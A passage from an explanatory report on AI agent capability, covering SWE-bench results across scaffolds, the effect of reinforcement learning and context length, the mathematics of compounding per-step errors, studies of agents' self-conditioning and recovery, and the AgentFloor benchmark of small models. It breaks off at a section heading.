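| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

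The last three figures come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table of 88 results whose oldest models date from 2025. The closest match for 2024 is SWE-agent, the same team's earlier scaffold, which adds special tools for viewing and editing files. *UTBoost* (2025) lists those scores. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from a survey of scaffolds, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

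The change of scaffold probably makes the rise look smaller than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% of the problems with SWE-agent, according to *Satori-SWE* (2025), about five points more than with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. If the scaffold made a similar difference for the 2024 models, they would have scored even lower with mini-SWE-agent.

Even mini-SWE-agent has changed a little. Version 1 picked commands out of the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calling, and the SWE-bench team warns that their results may not be comparable. Results also vary between testers. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in the team's own run, while Vals AI measured 78.2%. These differences are small compared with a rise in scores from about 20% to nearly 80%.

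The score for Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret because it is well above the rough ceiling of 84% implied by OpenAI's audit. Either many of the faulty problems were solvable after all, or the model's training data included details of the solutions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because so many now score near the top.

The gains were largest on the longer jobs. GPT-5 solved 84% of the problems that would take a person under 15 minutes and 26% of the 42 that would take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% of the shorter group and 90% of the longer one. METR, which measured a wider range of tasks, also found that later models could complete longer ones. Its 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a roughly 200-fold increase in three years. METR warns that its current tasks cannot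 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its values for later models show only that the horizon is long. It did not use one scaffold throughout, but in its own comparison the choice of scaffold mattered far less than the choice of model.

The price also fell. Xiao estimated that a small AutoGPT task cost $14.40 in 2023. In the Vals AI runs, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per problem on average, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% of the problems at about one cent each. Letting the loop run longer would rarely turn a failure into a success. The SWE-bench team wrote that agents "succeed fast, but fail slowly." Most models that solve a problem do so within 50 steps, and GPT-5 gained little after 30.

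### Longer context and native tool calling

Between 2023 and 2026, developers gave models longer context windows and built-in tool calling, trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, and made them better at almost everything else. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. A compute cap would hold agents back if the rise comes mostly from general ability gained through large training runs. If it comes from a training method or a better interface, a developer could apply the same improvement to a model under the cap.

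Native tool calling means that the developer has trained the model to produce structured calls and the interface returns them separately from ordinary text. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent didn't use it and instead looked for a command in the model's plain text. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported that this version scored 65% with a strong model. Native tool calling may make agents more dependable, but they can evidently work without it.

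A longer context window is a better explanation for why the simple loop works with later models. The version of GPT-4 in Xiao's example could hold 8,000 tokens. Mini-SWE-agent keeps its entire history, and an output of 10,000 characters takes up about 2,500 tokens, so three or four outputs of that length would have filled the window. The loop could hardly have run on such a model without extra software to summarise the history.

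A long context window was not enough to make a good agent. Claude 3 Opus had a window of 200,000 tokens and solved 18.2% of the problems. Cohere's Command A, a 2025 model with a window of 256,000 tokens, solved 7.8% in the Vals AI runs. It used about 81,000 tokens per problem, a seventh of what GPT-5 used, so it seems to have stopped early rather than filled its window. The loop requires a long window, but window length explains little of the later rise in scores.

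### Practice on multi-step tasks

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the case for reinforcement learning in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people, which seldom shows how to recover from the peculiar mistakes a model makes. A mistake puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model practices recovering from its mistakes. Lee thinks AutoGPT and BabyAGI drifted because their models lacked this practice. Reliable agents appeared in the second half of 2024, as developers were moving computing power from pretraining to later stages of training.

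The timing fits, but several things changed in those months. Training the same network both ways and comparing the results would provide stronger evidence. Lee describes an early case from around 2009, when Stephane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a network to play a racing game by imitating his own driving. The car kept leaving the track even after many laps of training. Ross then let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed, which gave it examples of steering back from the edge. It learned to stay on the track within a few laps. The network was still learning by imitation, but the examples now showed the right behaviour in situations that its own errors had created.

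For language models, Lee cites a 2025 experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They trained one model on new problems, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Imitation usually worked faster on problems like those in training. On unfamiliar problems, the model trained by imitation got worse as training continued, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones. The experiment supports Lee's mechanism, though it did not test an agent on tasks that take hours.

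Bug-fixing scores suggest the same. *Satori-SWE* reports that SWE-Gym-32B, an open model trained on recordings of agents repairing software, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands scaffold. In *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B, a general model more than twice as large, solved 4.4% with OpenHands, apparently of the same 500 problems. The OpenHands versions may differ, but the gap is wide. Because SWE-Gym-32B learned by copying successful runs, the benefit may come more from practice on multi-step work than from reinforcement learning.

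A model also needs some ability before reinforcement learning can improve it, because the training has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds.

### General ability

If general ability explains the rise, agents' scores should follow the models' results on tests that involve no tools, and improving a model at something else should make it a better agent. There is some evidence for both. Naik, Xu and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, found that their six models ranked in much the same order as agents as they do on general tests. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 allow a comparison closer to an experiment, because DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained network and then gave R1 much more reinforcement learning, largely on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. *Satori-SWE* reports that R1 solved 49.2% of the bugs and V3 solved 42.0% when both used software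 called Agentless. Agentless is a fixed pipeline that generates many candidate edits and picks one, so the comparison doesn't test persistence over a long run.

A remark in Lee's own article also supports the explanation based on general ability. Eric Simons, whose company makes the app-building tool Bolt.new, told an interviewer that the company had tried to build a similar product in early 2024 but failed because the models did not write accurate enough code. Newer models changed that in mid-2024. Simons was describing errors within single steps rather than an inability to recover from them.

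A more capable model need not be larger. In Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Lee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had held back two large models, Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus, and took this as a sign that the models were not much better. But in a later Understanding AI article, he cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Claude 3.5 Opus performed well and that Anthropic used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, some of Sonnet's ability came from the compute used to train Opus, which is not included in Sonnet's own FLOP count.

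The explanations overlap, because reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways to raise general ability. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described training against automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025, and said it gave so much capability for the money that it took computing power meant for pretraining. Practice on multi-step tasks has the best evidence of a separate effect, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to the leading commercial models' performance. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same pretrained network with and without agent tasks, at equal cost, and run both versions in the same loop.

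### How much the scaffold still matters

A plain loop is enough for a strong model to fix bugs, but a poorly matched scaffold can still greatly reduce how many it fixes. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared SWE-agent with an all-purpose scaffold on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to low effort, solved 54% with SWE-agent and 6% with the all-purpose scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% with SWE-agent and 26% with the all-purpose scaffold.

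Other researchers have found effects nearly as large. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) summarise a study in which Zhao and colleagues ran three lightweight coding models in six open-source scaffolds on 100 problems. For one model, the best and worst scaffolds were up to 44 points apart, and the ranking of scaffolds changed from model to model. Wang and Huang also describe a study in which Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on the GAIA questions. The choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

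It is disputed whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *Lita* (2025) proposes an "Agent Complexity Law", under which the gap between simple and elaborate designs shrinks towards zero as the model improves. Results in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* seem to fit it. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to Anthropic's own scaffold added 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a model that already solves most problems has less room to improve. As a share of the problems mini-SWE-agent left unsolved, the gains were 23%, 22% and 18%, a much gentler decline.

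The same ceiling affects *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three recent open models in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 scored between 96% and 98% on the full set of 642 tasks, a range of 1.7 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved between 41 and 45, depending on the scaffold. Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 21 and 32 of those 51, a range of 22 percentage points.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but found the reverse on harder GAIA questions, where the most capable model gained the most. Another study that Wang and Huang summarise, by Hu and colleagues, may reconcile the two results. It found that scaffolds helped strong models less on bug repair and more on open-ended work in a code repository. Strong models seem to need little help with short, familiar repairs but to make good use of it on harder jobs.

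A more complex scaffold does not always solve more problems. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. However, Vals AI found that Codex took under two minutes per problem, compared with seven for mini-SWE-agent, and cost half as much. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same model scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's plain scaffold.

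Weaker models can do worse when an open loop leaves them free to choose their own steps. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Qwen2.5-72B solved 26.8% of the problems in the fixed Agentless pipeline, but 8.6% in SWE-agent and 4.4% in OpenHands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in OpenHands, at 52.2%, compared with 44.6% in Agentless. Testing models only in an open loop would therefore overestimate how capable a model must be to fix bugs, since a fixed pipeline can get useful repairs from a model that cannot manage the work itself.

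*AgentSynth* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A scaffold with explicit planning and checking roughly doubled the success rates of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 at the easiest level, but the hardest level remained difficult for every model tested.

A model may also get the same score in two scaffolds but solve different tasks in each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, so it solved 38 in at least one. Some of this difference could be luck, because two runs in the same scaffold would also differ.

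### Failures that stay with the model

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a model's weaknesses persist when the software changes. The researchers ran six models in three commercial frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, on 580 scenarios such as handling email and customer orders. They sorted the failures into five types, including choosing the wrong tool, leaving out a necessary call and repeating a useless one. GPT-5.2 Pro left out a necessary call in about 57% of its failures in every framework. The share was 36% to 39% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which repeated calls more often. Changing frameworks moved no failure type's share by more than 3.3 points for any model, and no model's average score by more than 3.7.

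Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the frameworks, but the study's design is a greater limitation. They gave all three frameworks the same system prompt, tools and user request, and the average scenario needed only about two rounds of tool calls. This removed much of what distinguishes one scaffold from another. The averages also hide some large differences between frameworks, such as GPT-5.2 Pro scoring 86.0 on the email scenarios in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain.

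Results changed more when Naik and colleagues changed what the software did. They added checks before each tool call for wrong arguments, missing steps and pointless calls, and let the agent revise its plan. With Claude Opus 4.5 in LlamaIndex, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Across the six models, the gain ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of DeepSeek's improvement may have come from Sonnet's judgement rather than the scaffold.

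## The running-sum experiment and how errors compound

The later models gained most on bugs that would take a person hours, partly because errors compound. If a job has many steps and one wrong step ruins it, a small improvement on each step produces a large improvement on the whole job. This effect can also make a gradual difference between models look like a minimum level of ability.

### Per-step accuracy and task length

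Suppose that a task has *t* steps and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a success or failure on one doesn't change the odds on the next, and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. The chance of completing the task is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times:

P(success) = *p*^*t*

To find the longest task that the model completes at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*t* equal to *s* and take logarithms. This gives *t* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the length is

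*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed at 50% success | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 14 | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the 50% length, but it adds only half a point to the score on a test of single steps, and a tester would need several thousand questions to detect that difference reliably.

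Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this result to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If the 50% length starts at a single step and doubles at regular intervals, the required per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, although the length keeps doubling. People more often use the formula to argue that errors pile up and long tasks are hopeless. Yann LeCun, a critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

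The formula gives much shorter task lengths when users need high reliability. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 steps at a 50% success rate, 22 at 80% and one at 99%.

### Why gradual improvement can look like a threshold

On a 50-step task, a model whose per-step accuracy improves from 50% to 90% still fails more than 99% of the time. Success then climbs from 10% to 90% as per-step accuracy rises from about 95.5% to 99.8%. On a 500-step task, the same climb happens between about 99.5% and 99.98%. A researcher who tried a series of slightly better models on the 50-step task would see repeated failure, then a quick change to success, and might conclude that the models had crossed a minimum level of ability. On a 10-step task, the same models would improve gradually.

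This resembles a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply with scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. A sum with a four-digit answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so the score behaves like *p*^*t*. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores improved smoothly with size.

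Wei and colleagues had already accepted that scoring only exact answers could hide gradual progress. But Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that even with a continuous score that gave partial credit, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level.

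All-or-nothing scoring often matches what an agent's user needs. Someone who wants a flight gets no benefit from an agent that completes 49 steps correctly and then books the wrong date. The threshold is therefore real in practice, even if the underlying ability grows smoothly. But if the ability does grow smoothly, the threshold would be predictable from shorter tasks and would change with the length of the task.

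### The running-sum experiment

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their values, add them to the running total and reply with the new total. In the paper's example, the user first names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total down to −39.

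The model gets the knowledge from the dictionary and the plan from the list of words, so it only has to handle execution, which Sinha and colleagues define as carrying out steps already decided on. They measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With turn accuracy, one mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

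The main test used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

That is much sooner than a constant *p* would allow. A model that stayed at 99% per turn would reach the 50% mark after 69 turns. Reaching it within 15 turns means accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. Accuracy fell as the runs went on, so compounding a model's first-turn accuracy would have greatly overestimated how long it could continue.

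Larger models lasted longer, even though they had no obvious advantage in knowledge or planning and most of the smaller ones could do a single step perfectly. The gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, though no family had more than four sizes. On a short test of this task, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model would have scored the same.

The models looked up values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long sequences when these were separate tasks and they did not have to remember anything. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and combining the total with the lookups was harder still. Most of the mistakes therefore involved keeping track of the current state while doing something else. Some were formatting errors, such as when Qwen3-8B wrote its working in a space reserved for the final number.

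The experiment deliberately leaves out what a scaffold would provide. A short program could look up the words and keep the total without error, so a model that could write and run that program would need to get only a few steps right instead of hundreds. The results are evidence about steps the model has to carry out itself, such as deciding which file to read next or whether a test result matters. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

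### Models that copy their own mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy fell below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. This drop was smaller for larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, and increasing model size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after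 a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Self-conditioning cannot explain how soon a model makes its first mistake, because the history contains no mistakes until then. It makes no difference in a task that one error ruins, but in a task that allows repairs, it leads to further mistakes and makes recovery less likely.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the result. One is that the training rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text. The other is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The ordinary Gemma3 models still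 got worse as the share of errors in their history grew, even when asked to reason step by step.

A scaffold can partly prevent errors from compounding. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, because these contained fewer of its old mistakes. Dropping older turns works for a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, but it could remove essential information from a software repair. Telling models to recheck their previous answer helped Gemma3 early on but filled its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made new arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

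A second test measured how many words the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same network as V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the formula, completing 120 steps with 80% success would require about 99.81% accuracy per step, and completing 2,176 would require about 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

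The V3 and R1 results matter for a compute cap because they show that a developer can raise the number of steps a model completes more than tenfold without pretraining a larger model. The developer can instead add later training and let the model write more before it answers. Larger Qwen3 models still lasted longer than smaller ones, though, when tested again with thinking switched on and ten words per turn.

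It is harder to say how often self-conditioning causes failures in real work. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning, usually because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They admit that this judgement is subjective. An agent can also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it, not because of its earlier errors.

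### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked whether the same arithmetic fits real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on research-engineering tasks fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. This is *p*^*t* with human minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the formula becomes

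P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed half the time on two-hour tasks and a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 39 minutes and 99% on tasks of under two minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggests in its abstract that the pattern fits because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task.

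Ord gave up the constant rate nine months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he credits Gus Hamilton with an analysis that adds a second parameter, *k*, to the curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With a *k* of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant rate. It would succeed on 74% of half-hour tasks instead of 84%, and its 99% horizon would be about six seconds instead of nearly two minutes.

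Ord warns against trusting that last number. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and nobody has enough data to choose between them. The *k* values were similar for old and new models. Models improved because their risk of failure fell across tasks of every length, which is what a general rise in per-step accuracy would produce.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling risk even if agents neither settle into a task nor recover from early errors. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, and never recovers from an error, its average success falls to 48% at 50 steps because it has failed almost all the hard tasks. Over the next 50 steps it falls only to 45%. The risk appears to drop sharply, although it stays constant within each task.

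Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects the horizon curves in general. For typical curves, a falling, constant or rising risk within each task could produce exactly the same results, so no amount of single-run data can distinguish them. Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper that mixing tasks could have this effect.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, the agent's chance of succeeding on both of two runs of a task of length *t* is *p*^*t* × *p*^*t*, or *p*^(2*t*), the same as its chance of succeeding once on a similar task twice as long. This is also true for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If agents succeed on both runs more often than they succeed once on the longer task, their risk of failure must rise during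 a task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, double successes were more frequent than a constant or falling risk would allow. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis of these data that found the 50% horizon was about 2.3 times shorter for succeeding four times out of four than for succeeding once. With a constant risk, it would be four times shorter.

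These results undermine the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but they don't prove that agents become more likely to fail. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for longer. METR never observed one task at several lengths, so its data cannot confirm the second assumption. Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. Either way, a single *p* for all tasks is too simple. METR's earlier finding that GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others already suggested this.

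### Recovery and derailment

The formula also wrongly assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats *p*^*t* only as a baseline and describes a simple model with recovery. In each step, an on-track agent makes an error with probability *q*. An agent with an uncorrected error repairs it with probability *r* or fails permanently with probability *b*.

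With *q* at 3% and *b* at 5%, an agent that never repairs its errors has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If its chance of repairing an error, *r*, is 25% per step, its chance of surviving rises to about 60%. This is because only about one error in six becomes fatal, since *b*/(*r* + *b*) is 0.05/0.30. The agent still makes a damaging error in 3% of steps, but it survives about as often as an agent that makes a fatal error in 0.5% of them. A scaffold that helps a model notice and repair its mistakes could therefore help it as much as a large rise in *p*.

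These numbers are illustrative, but evidence suggests that agents often recover from errors and that success is less likely after one. According to figures collected by Wang, Wen and colleagues, 90.5% of GPT-4's file edits in SWE-agent eventually succeeded, but the rate was 57.2% after one failed edit. Part of this difference may come from the difficulty of the task, because hard files and awkward situations cause several errors in a row. In repeated runs on another benchmark, a tool call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, even after allowing for the model and the task.

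Agents are also more likely to notice an explicit error than a plausible wrong value. In another cited study, researchers injected faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit error messages in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

Their own study covers 95 failed runs from teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. Half of the original errors came within the first 18% of the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In the rest, they usually didn't mention the evidence, and sometimes acknowledged it and carried on. Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or bad plan. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

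The sample shows a lot about how runs fail but not how often agents recover, because it excludes runs with a successful recovery. Claude, a language model, did all the labelling, and people did not check most of the labels. In 88 of the runs, people had also marked where the errors started, and 59% of the starting points agreed to within one step.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the formula in their survey. They call independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for measuring departures, but doubt that it describes real agents. Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop, and it rarely recovered. These failures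 were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

Chen and colleagues conclude that outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous, and that nobody can yet predict which. Two agents with the same average success rate of 60% may therefore fail in different ways, one by making scattered small errors and the other by occasionally derailing completely. If the derailments are random, restarting the second agent from scratch may be an easy fix.

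### The search for a breaking point

If outcomes are so uneven, there might be a length at which agents suddenly stop working. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, HORIZON, to test for such a length by making tasks longer in a controlled way. A task's length is the smallest number of actions that a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200, for example, takes eight. The researchers lengthen a task by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several tasks together.

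Wang, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, with three runs at each level. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites, and later on operating systems and databases. The robot tasks got much harder with even a small extension. Except on the robot tasks, the two models' scores moved closer together after the drop, since both were failing most of the time. The researchers conclude that performance breaks down over a region that depends on the model and the kind of work, rather than at one universal point.

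The basic formula, *p*^*t*, doesn't predict such a sharp drop. For a given model, it predicts a smooth decline as the task gets longer, steepest at the start. It produces a threshold when the model improves on a fixed task. The drop on HORIZON could mean that the risk of failure at each step rises with length, as it did in the running-sum experiment. But the benchmark's levels count subtasks, and each extra level can add several steps or a harder kind of step. If the number of steps grows faster than the level, even a constant *p* could give a slow decline followed by a steep one.

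The researchers sorted the failures by cause, using a language model whose labels closely matched a human's on 40 runs. Faulty plans, lost information and forgotten instructions caused many of them. The researchers infer that larger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Results from two 2025 models are weak evidence for that claim, and later models' large gains on the longest SWE-bench problems are evidence against it.

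### Compounding and the competence floor

Compounding can produce a practical floor but not an absolute one, because *p*^*t* is above zero whenever *p* is. At 90% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, and 580 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. At 80% per step, it needs about 210,000 attempts for the same chance. Both agents would score zero in an ordinary test, but a patient user who can recognise a correct result could get one from the first agent. Voting on or checking each step could greatly reduce the number of attempts needed by raising *p*.

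A hard floor requires a step that the model never gets right. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the chance of success is the product of a different probability for each one. If a task has 49 steps at 99.9% accuracy and one at 10%, the success rate is 9.5%, although the average accuracy of 98.1% would suggest 38%. If the model can never do the hard step, it always fails the task unless a scaffold does that step in ordinary software or finds a way around it. Recovering from an error is also a step that an agent never gets right if it always repeats the failed call, as some very small models do.

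Shortening the task helps to tell these cases apart. If errors are only compounding, the agent should succeed on a shorter version at roughly the rate the formula gives. The GAIA results from 2023 allow a crude version of this check. GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored 30.3% on questions of about five steps. Squaring that gives 9.2% for questions twice as long, close to the 9.7% it scored on questions of roughly five to ten steps. AutoGPT scored 14.4% on the shorter questions, which would give 2.1% on the longer ones, or about five correct answers out of 245, but it got only one. The numbers are small and the longer questions also needed more tools, so neither comparison proves much. Still, AutoGPT's shortfall is what one would expect if its loop made the later steps harder than the early ones.

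## AgentFloor: sixteen small models on tasks of rising difficulty

Another way to tell compounding errors from a missing ability is to give small models short tasks of rising difficulty, with a new demand at each level. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this in May 2026 with AgentFloor, a benchmark of 30 tasks in six tiers. They tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 for comparison, in 16,542 scored runs.

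The benchmark has eight fixed tools in a simulated environment, where the same call always returns the same result. The scaffold is a bare loop that runs the model's tool calls. Each tier has five tasks. In the table, the tier E example comes from the benchmark, and the others are invented to show what each tier adds.

| Tier | New demand | Example | Average of the 16 open models | Best open model | GPT-5 |
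|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow an instruction without tools | Put four product names in alphabetical order | 72% | Gemma 4 26B, 100% | 80% |
| A | Make one tool call | Look up the price of a laptop | 72% | Three models, 96% | 98% |
| B | Use the result of one call in the next | Find a supplier's number, then use it to look up the delivery time | 57% | Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, 84% | 82% |
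| C | Choose the next call according to a result | Check the stock, then order the laptop or look for a substitute | 23% | Gemma 4 26B, 59% | 51% |
| D | Combine several sources and recover from problems | Compare prices from three catalogues, one of which returns an error | 13% | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 36% | 42% |
| E | Plan under constraints that stay in force | Put together a bundle of purchases in about eight calls and submit it | 2% | Ministral 3 8B, 16% | 10% |

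### The smallest model that passes each tier

Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliable at a given threshold only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reaches that threshold. By this rule, the smallest model to reach 80% on plain instructions is the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, and the smallest to do so on single tool calls is the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3. No open model reaches 80% on chains of two calls, although the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reaches 70%. No open model reaches 60% on branching, synthesis or planning.

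GPT-5 would fail the same test. It scored 82% on chains of two calls, but it did far fewer runs than the open models, so its interval is 71% to 93%. On the top three tiers it scored below 60%, even before allowing for uncertainty. No small model was reliable on those tiers, but this is not evidence of a minimum size, because GPT-5, which is presumably much larger, was not reliable there either.

Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 both scored 59.9% overall. In a task-by-task comparison they differed by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −4.0 to 5.1, which is within the ten-point margin Karmakar and Chatterjee had set in advance. Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task when run on a Mac. But the tie is due in large part to the tier without tools, where Gemma led by 20 points. Averaged over the five tiers that involve tools, Gemma scored about 52% and GPT-5 about 57%.

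### Newer small models against older large ones

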